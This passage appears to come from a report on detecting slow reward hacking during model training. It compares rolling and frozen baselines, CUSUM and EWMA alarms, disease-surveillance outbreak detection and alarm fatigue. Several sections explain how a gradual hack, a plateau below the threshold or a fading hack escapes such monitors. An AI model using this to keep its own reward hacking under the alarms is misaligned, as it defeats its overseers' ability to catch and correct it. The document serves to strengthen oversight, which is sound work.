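Factories face a similar choice when they start a short production run and have no history to compare it with. A self-starting control chart estimates the normal mean and standard deviation from all observations so far and tests each new one against them. In the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026), Bourazas calls the main weakness of these charts "shift absorption". If the process changes and the chart doesn't signal soon, the abnormal observations enter the running estimates and weaken the signal, even though the process is still abnormal. Bourazas says all self-starting charts have this problem and advises reacting quickly to the first signal.

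Because a self-starting chart never discards its early observations, it should absorb a ramp less completely than a rolling window does, but it still needs a long clean history to detect a slow one. By the same method as before, a rise of 0.01σ per step would need about 2,200 clean steps before it for the expected z-score to reach 3, which would happen about 600 steps into the rise. With 1,000 clean steps, the expected z-score would peak at about 2.4 and then decline.

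Updating the baseline only when recent data look normal doesn't fully solve this. *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning* (Huberts, Goedhart and Does, 2022) simulated charts with such a rule. Each chart started with 50 clean observations, then the process mean jumped by 0.5σ and stayed there. With the settings that the rule's inventors had proposed, more than 60% of the charts that check single readings updated their baseline with abnormal data before raising an alarm. The simulations covered only jumps, but a slow ramp should get past such a rule at least as easily because it starts with much smaller deviations.

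The same simulations also give a reason to keep updating the baseline. Estimates from only 50 observations are imprecise, so a chart needs wide limits to avoid false alarms. In one case, adding 115 observations that were all shifted by 0.25σ still made the limits more accurate on average, because the gain in precision outweighed the bias. On torque measurements from a truck factory, a frequently updated chart detected a real shift more than two batches earlier than one whose settings led to no updates. But Huberts and colleagues found that updating often made detection worse when there were already 500 or more clean observations, and they recommended against it in that case. A long training run can supply 500 readings, but they are a suitable fixed reference only if the metric would otherwise have stayed where it was.

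### Why operators use a rolling baseline anyway

Most metrics drift in healthy training, and the same metric can drift in different directions in different runs. Entropy usually falls, but in a coding-agent experiment in *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), it rose during training in the variant that reached the highest validation reward. Suppose a healthy metric drifts by 0.01σ per step for 10,000 steps. If the alarm's baseline is frozen after the first 100 steps, the metric's expected z-score passes 3 at about step 360, and the alarm soon goes off at almost every step for the rest of the run. With a rolling baseline, the operator would get only around 46 alarms, so few people would keep using the frozen one.

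A fixed reference can also make a detector less sensitive to later changes. In *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts*, Yoshizawa (2022) studied a method that estimates, at each reading, how long ago the data last changed. The original method starts from assumptions about the initial level. As the data kept stepping upwards, these assumptions fitted less and less well, and the method missed later steps. Yoshizawa's version restarts the baseline after each detected change. This suits data with clear jumps, but each restart discards the record of how far the metric has already moved.

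A monitor with a frozen baseline can also fail to catch a slow change in time. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) gradually corrupted the sensor readings of simulated robots and compared a monitor's prediction errors with a frozen baseline from the first 300 steps. Detection rates jumped from near zero to near 100% once the drift exceeded a certain speed. But each test allowed only 700 steps of drift. A steady change that a frozen baseline misses in that time may well become visible later, whereas with a rolling baseline, waiting longer doesn't increase the expected z-score.

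Some training methods also update the reference used to calculate KL, replacing the frozen copy of the model with a newer one every 100 steps or so. KL then measures only recent movement, and a rolling alarm on top of it would remove slow drift a second time. *What Broke & Why* recommends keeping the original copy if its purpose is to anchor the model. The book describes a failure in which reward and KL climb while scores on held-out tests fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. If KL rose steadily over those 200 steps, it would have to gain about 50 noise standard deviations for its expected z-score on a 100-step rolling alarm to exceed 3, even briefly.

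*Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (Tveten and Stakkeland, 2025) measured what operators gain and lose when a detector adjusts its baseline. The study added simulated overheating to records from 45 ship motors. Maintenance had changed the cooling on some ships, which permanently shifted the difference between measured and predicted temperatures. When the researchers made these shifts upward, a detector with no adjustment raised 189 false alarms. Two versions that adjusted their baselines raised only 4 and 10, but they caught 90% of the faults instead of 94%. With the shifts in their real direction, downward, adjustment raised the share of faults caught from 93% to 97%, because the old baseline had been too high and had hidden some of the overheating. Similarly, if a training metric falls during healthy training, a frozen baseline could miss a later rise.

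Both adjusting versions leave a gap between the present and the data they learn from, so that the baseline doesn't absorb a fault in progress. The gap should be longer than the longest plausible fault. This is practical for overheating, since the faults develop within hours and the researchers count a change as drift only if it lasts more than a day. Tveten and Stakkeland state that their method assumes faults happen faster than drift. Slow reward hacking violates this assumption because the hack can grow at the same pace as the healthy changes that the baseline is supposed to absorb. If both raise the metric by 0.01σ per step, the baseline can't absorb one without the other.

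## How much later does a higher threshold make the alarm?

If the baseline is frozen, a metric that keeps rising eventually crosses any threshold, so raising the threshold mostly delays the alarm. The delay depends heavily on the type of detector, and the alarm may never come if the hack stops spreading too early. The examples below use the same rise as before, 0.01σ per step, and assume at first that the operator knows the baseline mean and σ exactly.

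### Run length and delay

Statisticians call this task change-point detection. Readings arrive one at a time, their distribution changes at an unknown moment, and a rule determines at each step whether to raise an alarm. Two numbers describe how well the rule works. The average run length is the average number of steps between false alarms, and the detection delay is the number of steps from the start of a change to the alarm. A higher threshold lengthens both. *Sequential detection of a temporary change in multivariate time series* (Watson, Septier and colleagues, 2021) suggests comparing rules fairly by setting their thresholds to give the same average run length, then seeing which rule has the shortest delay.

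Individual runs vary a lot around the average. At a 3σ threshold, clean runs go an average of 740 steps before a false alarm, but about one in eight has one within the first 100 steps.

### Checking one reading at a time

On the example ramp, the metric's mean reaches 3σ after 300 steps and 5σ after 500. The alarm usually comes much sooner because noise pushes single readings over the limit while the mean is still well below it. The last column of the table accounts for this by adding up, step by step, the chance that a normally distributed reading crosses the limit.

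| Threshold | Average run length | Mean reaches the threshold | Average delay with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 740 steps | Step 300 | 92 steps |
| 4σ | 31,600 steps | Step 400 | 188 steps |
| 5σ | 3.5 million steps | Step 500 | 288 steps |

A published figure supports the calculation. Knoth's manual page for statistical software, *xDshewhartrunsrules.arl*, gives an average delay of 96 steps on the same ramp for an alarm with limits 3.07σ above and below the mean. The figure comes from *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (1991), which compared several types of alarm on steady rises.

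Raising the threshold from 3σ to 5σ delays the alarm by about 200 steps, which is how long the ramp takes to climb 2σ. If σ is about one percentage point, as in the earlier example of a spreading hack, the hack has reached roughly 1% of outputs when the 3σ alarm goes off and 3% when the 5σ alarm does. Many operators would accept that delay in exchange for almost no false alarms. But the delay is roughly the increase in the threshold divided by the slope, so if a hack grew ten times more slowly, the higher threshold would delay the alarm by nearly 2,000 steps.

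A persistence requirement can delay the alarm more than a higher threshold does. If the alarm needs 50 consecutive readings above 3σ, it typically takes more than 500 steps to go off on this ramp. Persistence rules that allow exceptions are much faster. Knoth also lists a version with a second trigger, which goes off when four out of five readings are more than about 1.1σ from the mean on the same side. This version slightly widens the single-reading limit to compensate, and its average delay is 73 steps instead of 96.

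### Adding up small deviations

A detector that checks one reading at a time ignores the evidence in all the readings just below its limit. The cumulative sum (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, collects that evidence. For a rise in the metric, it computes

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ₀ − k)

where x_t is the new reading, μ₀ the baseline mean and k an allowance subtracted at every step. The sum starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when it exceeds a limit h. In a healthy run the readings average μ₀, so the allowance keeps pulling the sum back towards zero. If the metric's mean moves above μ₀ + k, the sum grows. Bourazas explains that the best k for detecting a sudden shift is half the size of that shift, and a common default is k = 0.5σ, which suits a shift of 1σ.

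Without noise, the example ramp adds nothing to the sum for the first 50 steps, until it has risen by 0.5σ. The sum then grows by 0.01σ, 0.02σ, and so on, passing h = 5σ at about step 80. Noise makes the alarm come sooner here too. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* lists an average delay of 62 steps for k = 0.5σ and a slightly higher limit of 5.62σ, with an average run length of about 1,730 steps between false alarms. This detector gives fewer than half as many false alarms as the 3σ rule and still catches the ramp about 30 steps sooner. By then the metric has risen by only 0.6σ, which would be hard to see on a plot.

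The sum also shows roughly when the change began. Bourazas estimates the start as the step after the sum was last at zero, and an engineer investigating an alarm can then compare outputs from before and after that step. On a slow ramp the estimate tends to be late, because the sum usually stays at or near zero until the metric has risen by about k.

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives similar results. It computes

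z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)z_{t−1}

where λ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller λ gives older readings more weight. The average starts at μ₀, and an alarm goes off when it moves too far from μ₀. Knoth, Woodall and Tercero-Gómez (2021), in *The Case against Generally Weighted Moving Average (GWMA) Control Charts*, give its long-run variance as σ²λ/(2 − λ), so with λ = 0.133 its noise is only about 27% as large as that of a single reading. Unlike a rolling baseline, an EWMA alarm smooths the readings and leaves the reference where it was.

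The figures in the next table come from Knoth's manual page on single-reading rules and *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift*. All four alarms respond to changes in either direction and have similar average run lengths, around 465 steps.

| Average delay, by slope | 0.01σ per step | 0.1σ per step | 1σ per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single readings | 96 steps | 19 steps | 3.4 steps |
| Single readings plus four out of five | 73 steps | 15 steps | 3.6 steps |
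| EWMA, λ = 0.5 | 71 steps | 15 steps | 3.1 steps |
| EWMA, λ = 0.133 | 54 steps | 13 steps | 3.6 steps |

The choice of detector matters little for a steep rise, a lot for a slow one, and even more for a small jump. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a 3σ rule takes 44 steps on average to detect a sudden, lasting shift of 1σ, whereas a CUSUM and an EWMA with slightly fewer false alarms take about 10. The difference is smaller on a ramp because the ramp keeps growing until even the 3σ rule, which checks each reading separately, is very likely to detect it.

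Some evidence suggests that these methods work for monitoring machine learning. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration applied them to medical images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024). They found 3σ limits effective for spotting individual images of the wrong kind and CUSUM good at quickly detecting small, persistent shifts. In a simulation with 100 chest X-rays a day, they took no more than two days to detect a rise in the share of unsuitable images from 0–1% to 3–5%. However, the images came from outside the model being monitored, and a model in training changes as it learns.

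### What the optimality theorems cover

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, compared rules by their worst-case expected delay, which assumes the least favourable moment for the change and the least favourable readings before it. Lorden showed that, among rules with an average run length of at least γ, the delay of Page's CUSUM rule comes arbitrarily close to the shortest possible, in relative terms, as γ grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal for finite γ as well.

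Both results apply to independent readings that switch suddenly from one known distribution to another. They also apply, in a sense, to the single-reading alarm. Bourazas points out that a 3σ rule is a CUSUM with k = 3σ and h = 0, which makes it the best detector for a sudden jump of 6σ. By the same reasoning, raising the threshold to 5σ makes the alarm the best detector for a sudden jump of 10σ, which is nothing like slow exploitation.

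No single k is ideal for a ramp because the deviation keeps changing size, but a smaller k detects slow ramps sooner. In the figures that Knoth reproduces for an average run length of about 1,730, a CUSUM with k = 0.25σ detects the example ramp in 57 steps, while one with k = 0.75σ takes 69. On a ramp of 1σ per step, the CUSUM with k = 0.75σ is faster. *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes subject to drifts* (Zou, Liu and Wang, 2009) compared five types of detector and found that one designed for linear trends performed best overall when the average run length was very large. At practical run lengths, a generalised form of EWMA also gave balanced protection against slow and fast drifts.

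A detector designed for ramps needs more memory. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) studies changes that continue to develop after they start. It shows that the best statistic for such changes can't be computed from its previous value and the new reading alone, because a high new reading may make an earlier starting point more plausible. The paper's detector instead keeps a window of recent readings and tests every possible starting point in it. The reference distribution stays fixed, so the change does not become part of the baseline, as it would with a rolling baseline.

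### The price of fewer false alarms on a ramp

Liang and colleagues also prove how quickly any detector could react if the operator knew the exact form of the change. They measure evidence by the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable a reading is if the change has happened than if it hasn't. When the required average run length γ is large, the shortest achievable delay is approximately the time the expected evidence takes to reach a total of ln γ.

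Applying this theorem to a steady ramp takes a few lines of arithmetic, which do not come from the paper. A reading taken i steps into the ramp has a mean βi above the baseline, so with normal noise its expected evidence is (βi)²/(2σ²). Over n steps this adds up to about β²n³/(6σ²). Setting the total equal to ln γ gives

delay ≈ (6σ² ln γ / β²)^(1/3).

For β = 0.01σ, the delay is about 75 steps when γ is 1,000 and 94 steps when γ is 1,000,000. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer would lengthen the delay by only about 26%. For a sudden shift of size d, the same method gives a delay of 2σ² ln γ/d², which would double. The delay grows less for a ramp because each additional step adds more evidence than the one before.

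The formula is an approximation for large γ, and published figures show that it is inaccurate at ordinary run lengths. At an average run length of 1,730, it predicts a delay of about 76 steps, but the best EWMA in Knoth's list takes 56. It also underestimates the percentage by which the delay grows when false alarms become rarer. When the average run length of a CUSUM with k = 0.25σ rises from about 740 to 1,730, the listed delay grows by about 10%, while the formula predicts 4%. Subtracting 4.6 from ln γ makes the formula match the EWMA figure. With this rough correction, the delay grows by nearly 60%, from about 52 steps at γ = 1,000 to about 82 at γ = 1,000,000.

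Even so, the operator would wait only about 30 steps longer. With a single-reading rule, the same reduction in false alarms requires raising the threshold from 3.09σ to 4.75σ, which increases the average delay from about 100 steps to 263. An operator who can't tolerate any more false alarms would do better to switch to a detector that accumulates evidence, with a strict threshold.

The added delay is also small if the hack grows exponentially, a case that Liang and colleagues work out themselves. Evidence then grows with the square of the deviation, so it doubles in half the time the deviation takes. If the deviation doubles every 50 steps, raising γ from 1,000 to 1,000,000 delays the alarm by about 25 steps.

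### When a delay becomes a miss

All these delays assume that the metric keeps rising. But a hack may work on only some types of task, so its share of outputs may stop growing once it has spread to all of those tasks. If the metric settles below the alarm's threshold, only noise can trigger the alarm. Suppose it settles 1σ above the baseline. A 3σ alarm then goes off after 44 steps on average, but a 5σ alarm takes 31,600. If 5,000 steps remain, the 5σ alarm has about a 15% chance of going off before the run ends. For a plateau at 2σ, the average wait is 6 steps with the 3σ alarm and 740 with the 5σ alarm.

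Raising the limit h of a CUSUM delays the alarm much less. In run-length tables from the software company SAS, with k = 0.5σ, going from h = 4σ to h = 6σ increases the average run length before a false alarm from 335 steps to 2,553, but increases the wait for an alarm on a 1σ plateau only from 8 steps to 12. On the example ramp, ignoring noise, the alarm comes seven steps later.

Raising k is more dangerous, because a CUSUM can barely detect a plateau less than k above the baseline. At such a plateau, the sum keeps falling back towards zero, and only an unlikely series of high readings can trigger the alarm. If h is 5σ and the metric settles 0.5σ above the baseline, the alarm goes off after 38 steps on average with k = 0.5σ. With k = 1σ it takes 931 steps, which is also the average time between false alarms with the original setting. For a plateau at 0.25σ, the average wait goes from 142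 steps to about 9,000.

An operator who raised k could lower h again to recover some sensitivity. The table, based on the SAS figures, compares four CUSUMs with average run lengths of roughly 2,000 steps.

| k | h | Average run length | Delay for a 0.25σ plateau | Delay for a 0.5σ plateau | Delay for a 1σ plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 10σ | 2,072 steps | 125 steps | 37 steps | 14 steps |
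| 0.5σ | 6σ | 2,553 steps | 251 steps | 51 steps | 12 steps |
| 1σ | 3σ | 1,963 steps | 443 steps | 118 steps | 17 steps |
| 1.5σ | 1.9σ | 1,762 steps | 596 steps | 211 steps | 34 steps |

A small k with a high h is clearly the better choice for finding low plateaus. Operators may still prefer a larger k if they don't care about small changes. Knoth, Woodall and Tercero-Gómez note that papers comparing detectors usually assume that every change needs quick detection, however small. They recommend a different approach when some changes are too small to matter. For reward hacking, that judgment should depend on the harm a hack does, which σ doesn't measure. An exploit in 0.5% of outputs could be trivial or serious.

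A hack that fades over time can also escape detection. Liang and colleagues require evidence to keep accumulating fast enough. If the expected evidence per reading shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of steps since the change began, the total grows only logarithmically, so waiting longer helps very little and even good detectors perform extremely poorly.

### Why these figures can't be copied into a training run

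The published run lengths assume independent readings, but a training metric that is high at one step is often still high at the next. In an example from Bourazas, a CUSUM with a nominal average run length of 200 steps has an actual average of 38 if each reading carries over half of the previous reading's deviation from the mean.

The usual remedy is to predict each reading from earlier ones and apply the CUSUM to the prediction errors. This restores the run length but weakens the signal. In the same example, a lasting shift appears in the errors at half its original size, while their standard deviation is still 87% of the metric's. By the ramp formula, a slow rise would take about 44% longer to detect than with independent readings.

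Noise can also change during a run. When the standard deviation doubles, the average run length of the same CUSUM falls from 200 steps to about 15, even though the mean hasn't changed. If the noise shrinks, a limit based on its earlier level becomes stricter than intended. The noise in a flag rate changes with the rate itself. With 500 outputs per batch, the sampling standard deviation is about 0.4 percentage points at a rate of 1% and 1.8 points at 20%. Bourazas gives a CUSUM for counts that takes this into account. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, it would add the number of flagged outputs in each batch and subtract about 36.

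Errors in the baseline matter more for a sensitive detector. The mean of 100 independent readings has a standard error of 0.1σ. If the estimated mean is too low by that amount, the average run length before a false alarm falls from 931 steps to about 415 for a CUSUM with k = 0.5σ and h = 5σ. If the estimate is too high, detection is slower. On a ramp of 0.0005σ per step, the best CUSUM in Knoth's list goes off after 345 steps. The metric has then risen by only 0.17σ, so an operator with a 100-step baseline could not rely on the alarm.

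The biggest problem is still healthy drift, which Liang and colleagues rule out by assuming that the distribution before the change is known and stays the same. A CUSUM detects a healthy drift of 0.01σ per step as quickly as a hack that causes the same drift. Raising the threshold h doesn't solve the problem because the sum grows roughly with the square of time. To avoid an alarm over 1,000 steps of this drift, a detector with k = 0.5σ would need a threshold of about 4,500σ instead of 5σ.

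A frozen CUSUM therefore works best on a metric that stays level in healthy runs. The flag rate may do so if the mix of tasks and the judge stay the same. KL and entropy normally drift, so they are poor choices unless the operator can remove that drift or use a newer test that responds only to harmful change.

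## What have disease surveillance systems learned about moving baselines?

Health departments have used alarms with short moving baselines since the early 2000s, and researchers have measured how many outbreaks these alarms miss. In syndromic surveillance, software counts how many people seek care each day with symptoms such as fever and cough, and alerts an epidemiologist when the count looks unusually high, before any laboratory has confirmed a disease. The problem resembles the one in training because the counts drift for harmless reasons, most alerts are false, and an outbreak may build gradually. Dunfee and Hegler (2007), in *Biological Terrorism Preparedness*, point out that a biological attack that sent hundreds of extra patients to an emergency room would soon be obvious, but one that raised the numbers very gradually might go unnoticed for weeks.

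### The C1, C2 and C3 rules

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed its Early Aberration Reporting System for short-term use at events such as the Olympic Games, which have little past data for comparison. After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, many health departments adopted it for everyday surveillance. It offers three rules that need less than two weeks of past data.

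C1 is a rolling z-score with a window of seven days. If Y(t) is today's count,

C1(t) = (Y(t) − mean of the previous 7 days) / (standard deviation of those 7 days),

and the alarm goes off when C1 exceeds 3. C2 uses the same formula and threshold but skips the two most recent days, so its baseline runs from nine days ago to three days ago. The gap keeps the first days of an outbreak out of the baseline. C3 adds up the last three values of C2, after subtracting 1 from each and replacing negative results with zero:

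C3(t) = max(0, C2(t) − 1) + max(0, C2(t−1) − 1) + max(0, C2(t−2) − 1).

C3 raises an alarm when the sum exceeds 2. Like a CUSUM, it accumulates small deviations, but only over three days and against a moving baseline.

The earlier calculation also applies here. On a steady rise so steep that noise hardly matters, C1 levels off at 1.85 and C2 at 2.78, so neither is expected to reach the alarm threshold of 3. C3 would reach 5.3 and trigger an alarm. Seven days are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If daily counts were independent and normally distributed, C1 would give a false alarm on about one day in 65, compared with one in 740 if the mean and standard deviation were known exactly.

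### Outbreaks that outlast the baseline

Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee (2008), in *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods*, compared the three rules with a CUSUM in 12 simulated scenarios. The scenarios had high or low counts, more or less noise, and a strong, weak or absent seasonal cycle. The simulated outbreaks lasted 3 to 15 days, rising in a straight line to a peak and then falling. The researchers set every threshold so that false signals came 100 days apart on average.

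Their CUSUM added up prediction errors instead of raw counts. Each day, the software fitted a straight line to the most recent counts, adjusting for the day of the week where needed, and used it to predict the next count. With a 56-day baseline, this method beat C1, C2 and C3 in every scenario. Those three rules generally detected less than 30% of outbreaks, except for the largest ones.

In one scenario with high counts, the noise had a standard deviation of 10 visits a day and a medium-sized outbreak peaked at 22.5 extra visits. C1 and C2 caught roughly 25% to 35% of these outbreaks, while the 56-day CUSUM caught nearly 80% of those that lasted 15 days. When C1 and C2 caught an outbreak, they were sometimes a day or two faster. In a scenario with low counts, C1 missed 85% to 90% of all outbreaks. CUSUMs with baselines of 30 or 56 days caught nearly all the large outbreaks, taking about four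 days on average when the outbreak lasted 15 days.

The short baselines did badly because an outbreak raises them before it peaks. A medium-sized 15-day outbreak takes eight days to reach its peak of 2.25 noise standard deviations, and by then the previous seven days all belong to the outbreak. Ignoring the seasonal cycle, the expected value at the peak is about 1.0 for C1 and about 1.4 for C2. Among the largest outbreaks, C1 missed a larger share of the long ones than of the shorter ones, even though a long outbreak gives an alarm more days to go off. Fricker and colleagues attribute this to outbreak days entering the baseline.

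The winning method also had a moving baseline, so the results do not favour frozen baselines over moving ones. Performance depended on how long the baseline was compared with the outbreak. The 56-day baseline was almost four times as long as the longest outbreak, whereas a seven-day baseline was less than half as long as that outbreak. With a seven-day baseline, the CUSUM performed about the same as C1, C2 and C3. The CUSUM also benefited from accumulating evidence. An alarm that checked the same 56-day prediction errors one at a time caught noticeably fewer outbreaks.

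Jackson, Baer and colleagues, in *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, had tested C1, C2 and C3 on real counts a year earlier. They added 310 kinds of simulated outbreak to emergency-department data from Seattle and King County and set each method to give one alert per 100 days. They also tested a regression, based on three years of data, that adjusted for weekday, month, holidays and long-term trend. The table gives the share of outbreaks that each method caught. The second column, which is not from the study, gives the share that an alarm going off at random on 1% of days would catch.

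| Outbreak length | Random alarm | C1 | C2 | C3 | Three-year regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1% | 60% | 58% | 45% | 73% |
| 4 days | 4% | 40% | 44% | 40% | 58% |
| 8 days | 8% | 28% | 36% | 35% | 51% |
| 16 days | 15% | 23% | 31% | 30% | 48% |
| 32 days | 27% | 27% | 31% | 27% | 48% |

For outbreaks of 32 days, C1 and C3 did no better than the random alarm. This is partly because the baseline absorbed the outbreaks, and partly because each outbreak had 5 to 50 cases in total, however long it lasted, so longer ones added fewer cases per day and were harder for any method to find. C1 and C2 differ only in the two-day gap, so comparing them separates the two effects. The gap made almost no difference for one-day outbreaks but raised the share caught from 28% to 36% for eight-day outbreaks.

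The regression did best at every length, partly because it accounted for weekday patterns, which the other rules did not. But even with three years of history, it missed about half of the longest outbreaks. Jackson and colleagues concluded that none of the methods they tested reliably detected slowly increasing outbreaks at this alert rate. They added that a doctor, or an epidemiologist looking at a plot, would probably notice the large surges that the methods did detect.

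### Fewer false alarms without a higher threshold

One false alarm every 100 days is tolerable for a single hospital, but Dunfee and Hegler calculate that a system watching 1,000 hospitals would get about ten a day. In *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009) improved the baseline instead of raising the threshold, the obvious response. Using real counts from BioSense, a national surveillance system that used a version of C2, they added extra cases to see how many the rule would catch. After each change, they reset the threshold so that alerts still occurred on 1% of days.

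In data from 308 military health facilities, mostly outpatient clinics, the original rule caught 40.6% of the increases. Adjusting for that day's total visits raised this to 43.9%. Setting a minimum standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.2 raised it to 70.8%. Lengthening the baseline from 7 days to 28 raised it to 79.4%, and using separate baselines for weekdays and weekends raised it to 82.0%.

The minimum standard deviation produced the biggest gain. After a quiet week, the estimated standard deviation could be so close to zero that one or two extra patients set off an alert. Removing these nuisance alerts let the researchers lower the threshold without exceeding the 1% limit, which made the rule more sensitive to real increases. A rolling alarm on a training metric can have the same fault if the metric is unusually steady for one window. Raising the threshold in response reduces sensitivity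 everywhere, while a minimum standard deviation removes mainly the alarms that the steady window caused.

Not every change helped in every dataset. In data from hospital emergency departments, the best combination of changes raised sensitivity from 40.2% to 64.8%, but using separate baselines for weekdays and weekends lowered it to 62.1%. These departments were about equally busy every day, so splitting the baseline only made the software rely on older data.

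Tokars and colleagues added only one-day increases, which cannot contaminate their own baselines, so the study did not test absorption. The longer baseline helped because it gave a steadier estimate of the standard deviation; it did not make the predicted counts more accurate. Gangnon and Bellazzini, in *Choice of Baseline Period for Limited Baseline Aberration Detection Methods*, also added one-day increases, to counts from a Wisconsin hospital. Lengthening the baseline from 7 to 28 days raised the share of fever increases caught from 49% to 59%, with slightly fewer flagged days overall. Longer baselines therefore have an advantage even for sudden changes, apart from their effect on slow ones.

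### Slow starts, long trends and correlated days

The most favourable results for short baselines come from the CDC itself. *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data* (Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues, 2005) ran the three rules on 56,000 simulated six-year series and included outbreaks that started slowly. Averaged over the four versions of each type, C2 caught about 76% of both slow-starting and fast-starting outbreaks. A slow start delayed detection from about one day to a little over two, but hardly made it less likely.

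But even the slow-starting outbreaks were mostly over within about two weeks, and most of their cases came in a late surge that C2 could detect. The study also kept the rules at their standard thresholds and counted an outbreak as caught if an alert occurred on any day of it, even by chance. C3 had the highest overall sensitivity, at 82% compared with 71% for C2 and 60% for C1, but it also went off on 4.6% of clean days, compared with 3.0% for C1 and C2. At equal alert rates, C3 caught slightly fewer outbreaks than C2 in the Seattle data.

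The comparison between C1 and C2 is more informative because their false-alarm rates were the same. The two-day gap raised sensitivity by 11 percentage points.

Hutwagner and colleagues also tested a CUSUM that compared each count with the average for the same time of year over the previous five years. This method works badly when counts have a long-term trend. In one simulated series with a trend, it flagged 78% of clean days, while the three short-baseline rules flagged 2% to 3.5%. In another, it flagged almost no clean days but caught only 39% of outbreaks, while the short-baseline rules caught about 97%. The trend presumably ran upwards in the first series and downwards in the second. The short-baseline rules worked on both because older counts dropped out of their baselines within days. A rolling baseline adjusts to healthy drift in training in the same way.

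These simulations did not allow for serial correlation, in which a high count one day makes a high count the next day more likely. Zhu, Wang and colleagues, in *Initial Evaluation of the Early Aberration Reporting System*, found moderate correlation in respiratory infections at a Florida hospital and built it into their simulations. The correlation increased false alarms at a given threshold. With the false-alarm rate held at 4%, it reduced the chance of detection from about 20% to 7.5% for a chart that checks each day's share of visits. C2 was the least affected, and its chance of detection fell from 22% to 20% at a false-alarm rate of 6%. They also found that C3 was no more sensitive than C2 when both had the same false-alarm rate, as in the Seattle data.

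Smoothing the counts first can create much stronger correlation between days. In *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for Daily Syndromic Surveillance Aberration Detection*, Noufaly, Morbey and colleagues applied the rules to seven-day running totals in simulations based on English data. Two consecutive totals share six of their seven days, so their correlation would be about 0.86 even if the daily counts were independent. C1 flagged 8% of the days outside the outbreaks it was meant to find, C2 17% and C3 19%. Some of these alarms came from large seasonal waves in three of the 16 types of data, because the researchers did not count those waves as outbreaks. But the overlap between totals probably explains much of the rest, and a gap between the baseline and the day being tested gives a correlated series more time to drift from that baseline. An operator who smooths a training curve with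 a moving average and then applies a rolling 3σ alarm would have the same problem.

### Which lessons apply to training metrics

The clearest lesson is that a baseline should be long relative to the change it is meant to detect. In the simulations by Fricker and colleagues, C1 did badly with outbreaks that lasted about twice as long as its baseline. A hack that spreads over 2,000 steps lasts 20 times as long as a 100-step baseline. To match the ratio of the 56-day baseline to a 15-day outbreak, the training alarm would need a baseline of about 7,500 steps, and many runs are shorter than that.

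Health departments adjust for predictable variation in total visits and weekdays, and engineers could similarly adjust for the mix of tasks in a batch before deciding that an alarm is too noisy. They should also be wary of using one multiplier for every metric, because a fixed 3σ rule can be far too noisy on one and reasonable on another. To keep false signals 100 days apart in every scenario, Fricker and colleagues had to raise C1's threshold to as much as 8.2 where counts were low and skewed, while the CUSUM on prediction errors needed only 2.9 to 4.2.

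The straight-line prediction that worked so well for the CUSUM is harder to apply to training alarms. In the high-count scenario described earlier, the seasonal cycle changed the expected count by up to 1.4 visits per day, and the 15-day outbreak rose by 2.8 visits per day. The fitted line could follow the season without following the outbreak because the season moved in one direction for months and the outbreak rose for only eight days. Slow reward hacking may last as long as the healthy drift, and a line fitted to recent steps would then follow both.

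Health departments also have years of data from the same hospitals, whereas a training run happens once. Earlier runs with similar tasks and settings could serve as a history, but they may contain hacking that nobody noticed. Farrington Flexible, one of the methods in the English comparison, deals with past outbreaks by giving less weight to baseline periods far above the model's prediction. It had the fewest false alarms but was the least likely to detect small outbreaks. This correction would mostly miss a slow rise, since no single period in it needs to be far above the prediction.

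Finally, outbreaks end, whereas reward hacking can persist for the rest of a run if training keeps rewarding it. An alarm that doesn't go off during a 15-day outbreak has missed it, which is why these studies report the share of outbreaks missed as well as the delay. An alarm with a frozen reference may have thousands of further steps in which to catch reward hacking, so the sensitivities in these studies could be too low for it, though not for an alarm with a short rolling baseline, which gains little from the extra time.

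## What do repeated false alarms do to the people who answer them?

The disease surveillance studies measured how often an alert went off during an outbreak, not how epidemiologists responded. After repeated false alarms, people may respond more slowly, or not at all, to an alarm that works exactly as before. They may also change its settings so that it goes off less often. The difference matters because changing the settings is also a possible remedy for slow or missing responses. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, where bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rhythm, breathing, blood pressure or blood oxygen looks abnormal.

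### How many hospital alarms need action

Papers on alarm fatigue often begin with the claim that 80% to 99% of hospital alarms are false or unimportant. Fernandes, Miles and Lucena (2020) give that range in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*. Likos and Tanrıkulu (2026), in *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care*, give 85% to 99%, and *Degree of Alarm Fatigue and Mental Workload of Hospital Nurses* gives 72% to 99%. *An Evidence-Based Approach to Reducing Cardiac Telemetry Alarm Fatigue* credits the 80% to 99% range to Gross, Dahl and Nielsen. When Gross, Dahl and Nielsen counted 4,393 alarms on community hospital wards, 20% needed action, which accounts for the 80% but not the 99%.

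A better source is *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016), which found 24 observational studies, all but one of which covered only one hospital each. The share of alarms that needed action ranged from under 1% to 36% across studies, so between 64% and more than 99% did not. The 74% to 99% given in the review's summary fits its intensive care studies but not all of its wards. These ranges show how much individual studies differ and are not averages. The alarms that needed no action include both those that were wrong about the patient and those that were right but didn't matter.

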